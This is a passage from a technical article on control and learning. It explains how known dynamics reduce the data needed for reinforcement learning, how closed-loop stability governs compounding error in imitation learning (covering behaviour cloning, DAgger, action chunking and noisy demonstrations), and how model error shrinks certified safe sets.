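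In a harder test, a simulated drone with six state variables had to reach a target through gusty wind without entering forbidden regions. The standard method for such problems uses the data to build a set of models that very probably includes the true one, then designs a policy for the worst model in the set. With 50 recorded gust trajectories, it guaranteed a success rate of only 38% on average. Pick-to-Learn, which used the same kind of model set only to propose policies, guaranteed more than 64%.

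In both tests, a data point is a recorded sequence of disturbances, plus the starting state where that varies. To test a policy on a data point, Paccagnan and colleagues have to calculate the trajectory the policy would have produced under those disturbances, using the system's equation. The method therefore makes good use of scarce wind data, but in these tests it also benefits from known dynamics.

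### Where a known model saves data

Thomas acknowledges that when engineers know something about the transitions, control-theoretic methods may need less historical data to find good policies. Most directly, they don't need data to estimate the transitions they already know. Thomas gives figures for a small grid world, a four-by-four board on which a program moves one square at a time. For a similar board, an algorithm from 2012 needs about $10^{17}$ steps to guarantee a nearly optimal policy when the transitions are unknown. Thomas's own methods need about 1,000 steps, but they guarantee only an improvement. If the transitions and the reward for each square are known, a computer can calculate a good policy without taking any steps.

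A model also rules out bad policies before anyone tries them. In the running example, the policy $u = -Kx$ gives the closed loop

$$x_{k+1} = (1.2 - K)\,x_k + w_k$$

near the target. Without the disturbance, this converges exactly when $1.2 - K$ lies between −1 and 1, so the stabilising gains are those between 0.2 and 2.2. The calculation uses no data. With the actuator limit and the worst disturbance included, a similar calculation shows that any gain from about 0.22 upwards keeps the state within 4.5 once it is there.

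An engineer without the equation might not know which way the motor pushes, and would then have to consider negative gains too. On a grid from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.1 there are 61 gains, and 42 of them do not stabilise the system. Bounding the mean return of all 61 to within 0.05, with 95% confidence that every bound holds, takes about 1,420 runs per gain, or about 87,000 in total. In practice the engineer would abandon most of the bad gains after a few runs, but would still have to try them on the machine to find out they were bad. With the equation, the engineer has only 19 gains to compare, and the total falls to about 23,000 runs.

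The largest saving comes from reusing one recorded trajectory to test any number of policies. Suppose the log shows that under $u = -0.7x$ the state went from 0.5 to 0.31 and then to 0.125. The equation predicts 0.25 for the first step and 0.155 for the second, so the disturbances were 0.06 and −0.03. Under the same disturbances, the policy $u = -1.2x$ would have taken the state from 0.5 to 0.06 and then to −0.03. Importance sampling could not have used this log to evaluate the new policy, because the old policy contained no randomness.

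All 19 gains can therefore share the same 1,200 or so recorded disturbance sequences, which can come from ordinary operation under the old policy. If the designer also knows the distribution of the disturbances, simulated runs can replace all of the recorded data. A million simulated runs bound the mean return of one policy to within about 0.001.

| What the designer knows | Gains to compare | Data needed |
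|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the dynamics | 61 | 87,000 runs on the machine |
| The equation, used only to discard gains | 19 | 23,000 runs on the machine |
| The equation, also used to replay disturbances | 19 | 1,200 recorded disturbance sequences |
| The equation and the distribution of disturbances | 19 | None |

Replaying disturbances is valid only if they do not depend on the policy. Gusts of wind occur regardless of what the controller does, but the bumps a robot hits on the floor depend on the path its policy takes. To handle the bumps, the designer has to include them in the model as a map or assume a worst-case bound.

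### When the equation has to come from data

Engineers who do not have the equation can try to estimate it, and for linear systems there are good results on how much data this takes. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, review them. Take a stable linear system with $n$ state variables and $d$ inputs, all of whose states are visible, and suppose that the inputs during recording are random. Up to a constant factor, and once the recording is long enough to excite every part of the system, estimating the system's matrices to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$ takes

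$$\frac{n+d}{\varepsilon^2\,\text{SNR}}\,\log\frac{n+d}{\delta}$$

steps, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how strongly the inputs and disturbances move the state compared with the size of the disturbances alone. The matrices have $n(n+d)$ unknown entries and each step supplies $n$ new numbers, so at least $n + d$ steps are necessary even without noise. Halving the error takes four times as many steps. Other results in the review show that no estimation method can do much better than ordinary least squares. The constant factors in these theorems tend to be large, so the formula is a better guide to how the requirement grows than to the exact length of a recording.

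A sharper approximation is available for a single state variable. Suppose the closed loop multiplies the state by $a$ at each step, with $a$ between −1 and 1, and the disturbances are independent and average zero. Over a long recording of $T$ steps, the error in estimating $a$ is then roughly normal with variance $(1 - a^2)/T$. Under $u = -0.7x$ the factor is 0.5, and estimating it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 1,150 steps, which is less than two minutes at ten steps a second. The 600 runs needed to bound the return of a single policy take 12,000 steps if each run has 20.

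A slower closed loop takes fewer steps to measure, because each disturbance keeps the state away from zero for longer and so gives more information about $a$. With $a = 0.9$, about 290 steps are enough.

The recording also has to contain enough variation, which control theorists call *persistency of excitation*. Suppose that neither the growth factor nor the strength of the motor is known. From data collected with $u = -0.7x$, we can then learn only that the closed loop halves the state. A growth factor of 1.2 with a motor of strength 1 fits this, but so does a growth factor of 1.9 with a motor of strength 2, and more data from the same policy won't help us distinguish them. Yet the gain $K = 2$ stabilises the first system and makes the second diverge. Adding small random variations to the actions lets us determine which system we have.

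Reinforcement learning researchers have long disputed whether it is better to estimate a model or to improve the policy directly from returns. In *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Tu and Recht (2019) settled the question for some linear systems with a quadratic cost. They compared two methods, neither of which is given the dynamics. The model-based method applies random actions, fits the system's matrices by least squares and computes the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were exact. The model-free method, *policy gradient*, adds random variations to the policy's actions and shifts the policy towards variations that are followed by lower costs.

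Because costs vary widely from run to run, users of policy gradient normally subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the expected cost. Tu and Recht analysed the method with three baselines and compared how far each method's policy remains from the optimal cost after $N$ runs of $T$ steps. The last column below gives the ratio for a system with 12 state variables, 4 inputs and 50-step runs, ignoring constant factors.

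| Method | Excess cost grows as | Runs needed relative to the model-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | $nd/N$ | 1 |
| Policy gradient, simple baseline | $T^2dn^3/N$ | 360,000 |
| Policy gradient, baseline of expected future cost | $Tdn^2/N$ | 600 |
| Policy gradient, baseline that also accounts for the chosen action | $d^2n/N$ | 4 |

The ratio of 4 understates policy gradient's disadvantage. Tu and Recht gave the algorithm the exact values of the last two baselines, which nobody can compute without knowing the dynamics. In practice, the algorithm would have to estimate them from additional data.

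They also compared methods for the simpler task of predicting the future cost of a given policy. Here the model-based method always needs less data in the long run than the standard model-free one, and on some systems the gap is at least proportional to the number of state variables.

The results describe only what happens as the amount of data becomes very large. The comparison with policy gradient also covers only systems that are stable without control, where the objective does not penalize actions and the actuators can cancel the system's own motion in a single step. It therefore excludes the running example, which is unstable without control. Tu and Recht chose this setting because policy gradient provably finds the best policy there.

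Known dynamics are the limiting case of the model-based method, where the matrix estimates are exact and the excess cost is zero without any runs. Tu and Recht prove that on a family of such systems, no method that starts without the dynamics can improve on the model-based rate of $nd/N$ by more than a constant factor, so a known model saves data even compared with the best possible learner. A known model also lets us calculate the cost of a policy. For the closed loop $x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k$, the Lyapunov solution $P = 4/3$ found earlier means that, starting from $x_0$, the squared deviations add up to $\tfrac{4}{3}x_0^2$.

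### What a known model cannot supply

Even with a known equation, engineers must measure how large the disturbances are, and measurements can only show that disturbances above the assumed bound are rare. If 3,000 independent steps in the running example contain none above 0.1, the engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than one step in a thousand exceeds it. At ten steps a second this takes five minutes, but that rate would still allow a violation every 100 seconds on average. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 3 million steps without a violation, or 83 hours. The model still reduces the number of runs needed, because every step provides a disturbance, whereas a whole run provides only one return.

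The historical data must also resemble the conditions in which the policy will work. Thomas gives the example of medical records from before a bacterium became resistant to a drug, which would make the drug look more effective than it now is. A model can also become outdated as the machine it describes wears, so some data must be used to check it for errors.

A safety proof holds regardless of how often the system starts from each state, but a policy's average performance depends on the mix of tasks. In the running example, the clipped policy $u = -0.7x$ brings the state close to the target within a few steps when it starts at 0.5, but can take more than 19 steps when it starts at 4.4. A designer choosing between two safe policies therefore needs records of where runs start, what loads the machine carries and which targets its users set.

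Finally, the designer needs a definition of good performance as well as a model. Tu and Recht assume a known cost function, which is reasonable when an engineer has written one down. But equations of motion cannot predict how comfortable passengers will find a car's braking. If the reward is a passenger's rating, the designer still has to collect hundreds of rated runs, and ratings of the old policy help only with situations that the new policy also produces. When nobody can express the goal as a reward, engineers often record an expert at the controls and train the policy to imitate the recordings.

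## How stability reduces the number of demonstrations needed

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce an expert's actions from recorded runs, called *demonstrations*. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, fits the policy to the expert's action in each recorded state. The number of demonstrations needed depends heavily on stability. A long task may need no more than a short one if the closed loop corrects small mistakes quickly, but the number can grow exponentially with the length of the task if the loop amplifies them.

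### How small errors compound

Ignoring the disturbance for now, suppose an expert controls the running example with $u = -0.4x$, so that $x_{k+1} = 0.8x_k$ near the target. If every demonstration starts at the target, the state and the action stay at zero. A policy that always outputs zero reproduces these demonstrations perfectly, but it does not correct deviations, so a deviation of 0.0001 grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. After 50 steps it reaches 0.91, and ten steps later it has passed the limit of 5.

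Now suppose that the learned policy responds to deviations as the expert does, but each of its actions is off by up to 0.01. The effect of each error shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step, so the state is never further from where it should be than

$$0.01 \times (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + \dots) = 0.05,$$

which is five times one step's error, however long the run.

The first policy fits the demonstrations better than the second, but only the second is usable. We therefore need two measures of error. The *on-expert error* is the difference between the learned policy's actions and the expert's in the states that the expert visited. The *execution error* is the same difference in the states that the learned policy visits when it is in control. *Compounding error* is the growth from on-expert error to execution error.

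Instability can make a policy's quality hard to judge during training. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* reports that single training updates to a neural network policy barely changed its behaviour-cloning error but caused sharp swings in its reward over long rollouts. The swings occurred because unstable closed loops amplified the small differences between successive versions of the policy.

The standard remedy is an algorithm called DAgger. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it as a loop that runs the learned policy, collects the expert's correct action for each state the policy reached, adds these actions to the training data and retrains the policy. This works, but it requires an expert to be available during training and puts an unfinished policy in control of the machine.

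### Measuring incremental stability

Incremental stability was defined earlier as the convergence of two trajectories of the same closed loop. To count demonstrations, we need to know how fast they converge. Take two runs, add an extra input $v_k$ to the action in one of them at each step, and let $\Delta_k$ be the gap between their states. The closed loop has *exponential* incremental stability if

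$$\|\Delta_k\| \le C\rho^k\|\Delta_0\| + C\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\rho^{\,k-1-j}\|v_j\|$$

for some $C \ge 1$ and some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The expert's closed loop in the running example satisfies this with $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.8$, as long as the actions stay within the motor's limits.

Some systems converge more slowly than this. Tu, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*, give a family of examples:

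$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta\,x_k\frac{|x_k|^p}{1+|x_k|^p} + \eta\,v_k$$

With $p = 1$ and $\eta = 0.3$, a state of 10 shrinks by 27% in one step, a state of 0.1 by 2.7% and a state of 0.01 by 0.3%. The pull towards the target weakens as the state approaches it, so small gaps close slowly. A larger $p$ makes the pull near the target even weaker.

To cover both kinds of system, Tu and colleagues define *incremental gain stability*. In the version their main results use, a closed loop has this property with exponent $a \ge 1$ if

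$$\sum_{k=0}^{T}\min\{\|\Delta_k\|,\,\|\Delta_k\|^a\} \;\le\; c_0\|\Delta_0\|^{\alpha_0} + c_1\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\|v_k\|$$

for every horizon $T$, every pair of starting states and every sequence of extra inputs. The constants $c_0$, $c_1$ and $\alpha_0$ belong to the system and do not depend on $T$.

If $a = 1$, the gaps over the whole run add up to at most a fixed multiple of the extra inputs (5 in the running example) plus a term for the initial gap. If $a = 2$, gaps smaller than 1 enter the sum as their squares, so the inequality allows many small gaps. For example, a hundred gaps of 0.1 add up to 10, but their squares add up to 1. Systems with exponential convergence have $a = 1$, and the family above has $a = 1 + p$.

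A designer can check this property with a certificate called an *incremental Lyapunov function* $V(x,y)$, which measures the distance between two states and must fall at each step, apart from an allowance for the extra input. For the expert in the running example, $V = |x - y|$ works because each step shrinks it by a fifth and the extra input adds at most $|v_k|$. The check uses the dynamics, which is why knowing them matters here.

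### The bound on demonstrations

Tu and colleagues assume a known system without disturbances and an expert whose closed loop has incremental gain stability. The learned policy must match every recorded action, and its own closed loop must have the same stability property. Up to constant factors, the number of demonstrations that is then enough is

$$m \approx q \cdot T^{\,2a(1-1/a^2)} \cdot \varepsilon^{-2a}$$

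Here $q$ is the number of adjustable parameters in the policy, $T$ is the horizon and $a$ is the stability exponent. The target $\varepsilon$ limits the expected execution error, which is the difference between the learned action and the expert's, summed over the steps of a run controlled by the learned policy. The bound holds with probability at least $1 - e^{-q}$ over the choice of demonstrations.

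| Exponent $a$ | Power of $T$ | Doubling the horizon multiplies $m$ by | Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies $m$ by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1.25 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| 1.5 | 1.67 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 16 |

For $a = 1$, the number of demonstrations needed does not depend on the horizon. It grows more slowly than the horizon as long as $a$ is below about 1.28. Because the constants are unknown in practice, the formula is more useful for comparing tasks than for deciding how many demonstrations to record.

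The proof turns a small on-expert error into a small execution error in three steps.

1. Start both policies in the same state. The expert's run is also a run of the learned policy's closed loop with an extra input, namely the difference between the two policies' actions. Let $E$ be the total of these differences along the expert's run. By incremental gain stability, the capped sum of the gaps is at most $c_1E$. If the gaps are all below 1, Hölder's inequality, a standard result about sums of powers, limits their plain sum to $T^{1-1/a}(c_1E)^{1/a}$.
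2. The difference between the two policies changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of state. The execution error is therefore at most $E$ plus a constant times the sum of the gaps.
3. Statistical learning theory limits $E$ to about $T^{1-1/a}\sqrt{q/m}$ when the policy fits all $m$ demonstrations. The factor of $T$ appears because a slowly converging expert spends longer away from the target, where the policies can disagree.

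For small $E$, the sum of the gaps dominates. Substituting the third result into the first gives

$$T^{1-1/a}\left(T^{1-1/a}\sqrt{q/m}\right)^{1/a} = T^{1-1/a^2}\left(\frac{q}{m}\right)^{1/(2a)}$$

and setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $m$ gives the bound.

The first step requires the *learned* closed loop to be stable; a stable expert is not enough. Tu and colleagues show this with a system in which two state variables double at every step and the expert cancels both immediately. Nearly all runs start with a deviation in the first variable, and a fraction $1/m$ start with one in the second. With $m$ demonstrations, the chance that none includes the second kind is roughly 37%. A policy that ignores the second variable then fits the data perfectly, but when a run starts with a deviation in that variable, the deviation doubles at every step. With 1,000 demonstrations and a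 horizon of 20, this policy's expected execution error is more than 2,000. A designer who knows the dynamics can see that the policy leaves the second variable unstable and reject it without recording another run.

The bound also limits how often the learned policy enters a forbidden state. Suppose the expert always stays at least 0.5 away from the forbidden states, and the expected sum of the gaps between its trajectory and the learned policy's is 0.05. By Markov's inequality, the learned policy enters a forbidden state in at most 10% of runs. This is much weaker than the guarantee from an invariant set, so a machine that must never break a limit still needs a safety filter.

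### Experiments with stable and less stable experts

Tu and colleagues tested the theory on a ten-variable version of their slowly converging family. The expert cancelled an added nonlinear term, and each method was trained on 250 demonstrations of 100 steps. The table gives the median distance between the expert's final state and the learned policy's when both start from the same state.

| $p$ | $a$ | Behaviour cloning | Cloning with a stability penalty | DAgger |
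|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.13 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 6 | 2.07 | 1.90 | 0.95 |

All three methods did worse as the expert became less stable. The penalty, a soft version of the stability condition, more than halved the error at $p = 1$ but made little difference at $p = 5$. DAgger clearly did best at $p = 5$, but the theory does not explain why. The paper's bound for a similar iterative method is worse than its bound for behaviour cloning, although the iterative method generally ended closer to the expert on the less stable systems.

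A separate test used a linear system whose fastest-growing deviation increased 3.6-fold per step without control. Plain behaviour cloning with 200 demonstrations failed badly, with a median distance from the target of 504 after 25 steps. For the iterative method, enforcing stability made a measurable difference mainly when the expert was close to unstable and there were few demonstrations.

The second main experiment simulated Laikago, a four-legged robot, walking sideways while random forces pushed it. The expert was a controller that planned the forces on the feet, and the learned policy had to reproduce those forces for up to 1,000 steps. Walking faster makes the expert's closed loop less stable. Behaviour cloning improved with more demonstrations, up to the maximum of 60, at 0.2 metres per second but not at 0.3 or 0.4. With an iterative method that kept the data from all earlier rounds,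 the robot never fell at the two lower speeds. These runs had no explicit stability constraint and no measured value of $a$, so they support the trend but do not test the formula.

### Two systems that look the same

If the dynamics are unknown, the designer cannot check whether a learned policy stabilises the system. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that exponential growth can then return, even when the system is exponentially stable both without control and under the expert, and the expert is smooth and deterministic.

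The core of their proof is a pair of systems that no demonstration can tell apart. With one choice of their parameter, the two systems are

$$\text{A:}\quad x' = 1.25x + 0.375y + u_1, \qquad y' = -0.375x + 0.5y + u_2$$

$$\text{B:}\quad x' = -0.9375x + 0.375y + u_1, \qquad y' = 0.5y + u_2$$

where $x'$ and $y'$ are the next values of the two state variables. Each system has its own expert, and both experts produce the same closed loop, in which $x$ goes to zero in one step and $y$ halves. If every demonstration starts with $x = 0$, both experts choose $u_1 = -0.375y$ and $u_2 = 0$, and the recordings are identical.

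A linear policy that matches these recordings must have the form $u_1 = ax - 0.375y$, but the recordings do not determine $a$. Each step multiplies a deviation in $x$ by $1.25 + a$ in system A and by $a - 0.9375$ in system B. Stability requires $a$ to be between −2.25 and −0.25 in system A and between −0.0625 and 1.9375 in system B, so no single value stabilizes both. The best compromise, $a \approx -0.156$, makes deviations grow by 9.4% per step in both systems, or by a factor of about 88 over 50 steps.

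Imitation can destabilise a system that is stable when left alone. In system A, $x$ would grow by 25% per step without its coupling to $y$. The expert's action $-0.375y$ removes part of that coupling, so a policy that copies it must also push against $x$ to keep system A stable. In system B, the same push makes $x$ oscillate with growing amplitude. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would not imitate the expert.

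A learner could reproduce a purely linear expert exactly from a few demonstrations, so the full construction adds a second region of the state space where the expert's action follows a complicated curve that the learner can only approximate. The learner's small error there moves $x$ slightly away from zero, into states with no demonstrations, and the deviation then grows.

The resulting theorem covers every method that learns only from the demonstrations, even if they include recorded rewards, and returns what Simchowitz and colleagues call a *simple* policy. Such a policy is smooth, uses only the current state, and adds no randomness that depends on the state. For any such method, some system in their family has an execution error at least proportional to $1.05^T$ times the best achievable on-expert error, up to a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. Over 100 steps, that factor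 is about 130. If the system is unstable without control, the factor becomes $2^T$ and the theorem covers every kind of policy, provided the system has enough state variables (about 37 for a 50-step task).

Earlier theory was more optimistic because it dealt with discrete actions, such as moves in a board game, where a learner can often match the expert exactly. With continuous actions, a learned policy's choice almost always differs slightly from the expert's, even when its average error is tiny.

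### What known dynamics change

In their Remark 3.1, Simchowitz and colleagues explain why their result depends on unknown dynamics. A designer who knew that the system was A could restrict the search to values of $a$ between −2.25 and −0.25, and deviations would die out. More generally, if the learned closed loop has exponential incremental stability with constants $C$ and $\rho$, and the policy's action changes by at most $L$ per unit of state, the extra cost of a run is at most

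$$\frac{C(2+L)}{1-\rho}$$

times the on-expert error, for any cost that changes by at most one unit per unit of state or action at each step. For the expert's closed loop in the running example, this factor is $2.4/0.2 = 12$, and it does not depend on the horizon.

Searching only among stabilising policies may take a lot of computation, as noted in the remark, and for neural networks it requires the verification methods described earlier. But it needs no extra demonstrations, because the model rules out non-stabilising policies in advance, as it does in reinforcement learning.

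Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid this result without a model. One example is the one-variable system $x_{k+1} = \pm\rho x_k + u_k$, where $\rho$ is greater than 1 and the sign is unknown. No smooth policy that uses only the current state can stabilise both versions. But a policy that alternates between $u = -\rho x$ and $u = \rho x$ reaches zero within two steps, because one of the two actions must cancel the $\pm\rho x$ term. A policy can also infer the sign from the system's response to an action, which amounts to learning the missing part of the model.

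In simulations on the paper's difficult system, the execution error of ordinary behaviour cloning rose during training even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions did better than all the learned policies because the system is stable when left alone. Policies that chose several actions at a time did better than ordinary cloning.

### Executing actions in chunks

In *action chunking*, a common technique in robot learning, the policy observes the state, chooses several actions and executes them all before observing the state again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can prevent compounding error when the system is stable without feedback. Control engineers usually distrust the technique because the machine cannot react to anything unexpected during those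 actions.

During a chunk, the actions don't respond to the state, so a deviation shrinks at the system's own rate. A badly learned policy can amplify the deviation only when it uses the state to choose the next chunk. Suppose deviations shrink by 10% per step during a chunk, and each new choice can triple them. The closed loop is then stable if $3 \times 0.9^\ell < 1$, where $\ell$ is the chunk length, so 11 steps are enough. If each new choice could multiply deviations by six, 18 steps would be enough. The required length grows only with the logarithm of this amplification factor.

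Zhang and colleagues prove that, for long enough chunks, the execution error is at most a constant times the on-expert error, whatever the horizon. Their theorem assumes that each chunk contains the actions a policy would take in a simulated system, and that the policy stabilises that system. The simulated system need not resemble the real one.

Chunking is harmful on a machine that is unstable without feedback. In the running example, a policy that observes a state of exactly zero would plan a chunk of zeros, and a steady disturbance could push the state past its limit during a long chunk.

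The main test was a simulated task from the robomimic benchmark in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. The policy output target positions for the robot's hand, and a fast low-level controller moved the hand there. With this controller, the system that the policy commands is stable, even if the arm alone would not be. The expert was deterministic and the policy received the full state, which ruled out some other common explanations for the benefits of chunking.

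With 100 demonstrations, executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate. Training the policy to predict more actions made much less difference than executing more of them. The success rate fell again for very long chunks, as one would expect when a robot acts for up to 1.6 seconds without new observations. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without a stabilising low-level controller, chunking made performance far worse.

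### Adding noise to the demonstrations

For systems that are unstable without feedback, Zhang and colleagues change the data collection instead of the policy. Software adds random noise to the expert's actions before the system executes them, but records the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, so the recordings include the expert's corrections.

In the running example, the demonstrations at the target contained only zeros. If noise moves the state to 0.1, the expert responds with −0.04, and for a linear policy without an offset, that one response determines the gain of 0.4. In larger systems, noise moves the state furthest in the directions where the closed loop amplifies errors most, so the demonstrations contain the most information about the corrections in those directions. They don't need to cover every direction, as they would to estimate the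 whole model.

The theorem requires smooth dynamics, a smooth expert and an expert whose closed loop has exponential incremental stability. If half of the demonstrations are noisy and half are clean, the execution error (here a sum of squares) is at most a constant times

$$\frac{T}{\sigma^2} \times (\text{error on the mixed demonstrations})$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. The horizon now enters as a factor of $T$ instead of an exponential. The clean runs matter because the noise can keep the system from ever passing through the states of an undisturbed run, which leaves the learner to guess what the expert does there. More noise helps up to a point, but smoothness limits how large it can be.

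On HalfCheetah, adding enough noise to the expert's actions improved behaviour cloning about as much as DAgger did, without running the learned policy during data collection. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones led to very poor performance at the highest noise level. The proportion of clean runs made little difference once there were enough noisy ones. Noise also worked reliably on Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, while DAgger sometimes did worse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the poor runs produced by its early policies. The noise had to be smaller on Humanoid because too much made the expert fall over.

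### Choosing a remedy

If the dynamics are known, the first choice is to fit the policy to ordinary demonstrations and accept it only if its closed loop passes a check for incremental stability. If the expert converges slowly, looking for a more stable expert is worthwhile before recording more data. For the Laikago robot, this could simply mean an expert that walks more slowly.

If the dynamics are unknown, the designer should test whether the system is stable without feedback, for example by replaying the same actions from slightly different starting states and seeing whether the runs converge. If the runs converge, chunking is the easiest remedy because it works with existing demonstrations. The chunks should be only as long as needed to stop deviations from growing, since the machine cannot react to disturbances during a chunk.

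If the runs diverge but the expert can recover from small errors, the designer should add noise to about half of the demonstrations and record the actions the expert intended. Where noise would be dangerous, a low-level controller that stabilises the system may make chunking possible instead. DAgger is another option if the expert is available throughout training and a safety filter or simulator keeps the early policies from causing harm. If even the expert cannot recover from small errors, none of these methods has a guarantee, and Zhang and colleagues consider such an expert unsuitable for imitation.

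## Finding and allowing for errors in the model

Every proof described so far holds only for the designer's equation. The designer therefore has to measure how wrong the equation is, make the proof allow for that error, and keep checking for larger errors once the policy is in use.

### How a valid proof fails

Suppose the true growth factor in the running example is 1.3, but the designer's equation uses 1.2, which is less than 8% too low. The full push can then keep the state from rising above $r$ only if $1.3r - 1 + 0.1 \le r$, so the real safe set ends at 3 instead of 4.5. The barrier filter with $\gamma = 1$ still allows any action that keeps the worst predicted next state within 4.5. At $x = 3$ it allows a request of 0.8, because $3.6 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 4.5$. Even with no disturbance, the state moves to $3.9 + 0.8 = 4.7$. At the next step the filter applies the full push, but the state still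 reaches $1.3 \times 4.7 - 1 = 5.11$, over the limit.

Despite this error, the system remains stable near the target by a wide margin. In the model, the ideal gain is 1.2, because $u = -1.2x$ cancels the growth and brings the state to zero in one step. If the true factor is 1.3, the closed loop becomes $x_{k+1} = 0.1x_k$, which still shrinks the state by 90% at each step.

A delay does the opposite kind of damage. Suppose the factor really is 1.2, but each command takes effect one step late. Ignoring the motor's limits, the ideal gain now gives

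$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k - 1.2\,x_{k-1}$$

The solutions oscillate, and their amplitude grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.2}$ per step (about 9.5%), doubling roughly every eight steps. The delay narrows the range of stabilising gains from 0.2–2.2 to 0.2–1.

In the 1980s, errors of this kind exposed a weakness in *adaptive controllers*, which adjust their own gains while they run. Several research groups had proved such controllers stable, assuming that the model had the right number of state variables. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) tested what happens when this assumption is false. In its best-known example, the model has one state variable and a time constant of one second. The simulated system also has a well-damped part that settles in a fraction of a second, which an engineer might reasonably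 leave out of the model.

In the model, the loop is stable for every positive feedback gain, but when the fast dynamics it omits are included, gains above about 17 make the loop unstable. A small persistent disturbance prevents the tracking error from disappearing, so the adaptation rule keeps raising the gain until the loop becomes unstable. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not rely on the adaptive algorithms of the time for practical designs. Later versions added safeguards, such as a dead zone that stops the adaptation when the error is small enough to be noise.

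### Turning prediction errors into a smaller safe set

The usual way to allow for model error has five steps:

1. Set aside recordings that played no part in fitting the model, and calculate the difference between each observed next state and the model's prediction.
2. Find a bound on these differences, preferably one that depends on the state and action.
3. Use the bound in place of the old disturbance limit.
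4. Recompute the safe set, and check the policy or filter against it.
5. Keep comparing predictions with outcomes while the system is in use.

Suppose the designer still believes the factor is 1.2, but has test recordings that cover the whole range of states. Since the true factor is 1.3, the prediction errors reach $0.1|x| + 0.1$, where the second term is the real disturbance. The condition for the safe set becomes

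$$1.2r + 0.1r + 0.1 - 1 \le r$$

and the solution is $r = 3$, the correct answer, although the equation still contains the wrong factor. At $x = 3$ the new filter accepts only the full push.

A single error bound for the whole range would have been too cautious. The largest error for states up to 5 is 0.6, which gives a safe set of only 2. Using the largest error for states up to 3, which is 0.4, again gives a safe set of 3. The argument is sound because the system never leaves the region where that bound holds. Each extra 0.1 of error shrinks the safe set by 0.5, and an error bound of 1 would reduce it to zero, since the motor would have no strength left over.

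Refitting the model can recover some of the safe states that an error bound excludes. If the true factor were 1.1, the errors would be just as large and the same bound would again give a safe set of 3, even though the system could be held anywhere up to the limit of 5. The bound depends only on the size of the errors, whereas a new estimate of the factor would also use their direction.

Some errors are too large to treat as a disturbance. With the one-step delay, the model's prediction is off by the difference between the last two commands, which can be as much as 2 when the motor switches from a full push in one direction to a full push in the other. No safe set exists for a disturbance that large. Adding the pending command to the state solves this. The calculation then gives 4.5 as safe if the pending command is a full inward push, but a limit of about 2.83 if it is a full outward push.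 Prediction errors that depend on earlier commands are a good sign that the model is missing a state variable.

Monitoring helps only if the alarm comes while the system can still recover. With the original filter, the wrong factor and a disturbance limit of 0.1, every prediction error beyond $x = 2$ exceeds that limit, whichever way the disturbance pushes. But with $\gamma = 1$ the filter would let the policy move the state from 2 to 3.6 in a single step, and from there the full push cannot stop the state from growing. With $\gamma = 0.1$ the state grows slowly enough that the alarm sounds before $x$ passes 2.9. The software can then apply the full push and hand over to a more cautious policy.

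### What past errors can promise

Suppose the designer has recorded 999 errors and uses the largest as the bound. If later errors come from the same conditions, so that every ordering of the recorded and later errors is equally likely, the next error exceeds the bound with probability at most 1/1,000. Over the next 1,000 steps, the expected number of errors above the bound is therefore at most one. The chance of at least one is about 50%, because the largest of all 1,999 errors is about as likely to be among the later errors as among the recorded ones.

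By the same reasoning, the stronger claim that there is a 99% chance of no breach in the next $N$ steps requires a recording of $99N$ steps. Covering one day of operation therefore takes 99 days of recorded errors. A physical argument for the bound, such as the greatest force the wind can exert, is more useful than a long recording.

A new policy can also invalidate the comparison by taking the system to states that the old one never visited. Suppose all the recordings come from the policy $u = -0.7x$. With the true factor of 1.3, the system then settles within 0.25 of the target, where the prediction error is at most 0.125. A designer who used this as the error bound would calculate a safe set that extends 4.375 from the target. At $x = 3$ the resulting filter allows an outward push of 0.65, which takes the state to 4.55. The state then goes to 4.92 and 5.39, despite a full inward push at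 each of these two steps. Testing the model on held-back recordings would not have revealed the problem, since they would come from the same narrow range.

If the designer plots the errors from the same recordings against the state, instead of keeping only the largest, the plot shows that the errors change with the state. They lie around a line with a slope of 0.1. By the earlier formula for estimating a closed loop, about 1,000 steps are enough to measure this slope to within 0.05. Extending the line to $x = 3$ requires assuming that it stays straight.

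When extreme errors are too scarce to count, engineers can estimate their frequency by fitting a probability distribution to all the errors, but the estimate depends on the distribution's tail, where there is the least data. For example, a Gaussian distribution and a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, both put about 5% of errors beyond two standard deviations, so an ordinary test set could hardly separate them by that measure. Beyond six standard deviations, the Gaussian predicts one error in 500 million steps, and the t distribution predicts one in about 1,700. At ten steps a second, those rates correspond to once in 19 months and once every three minutes.

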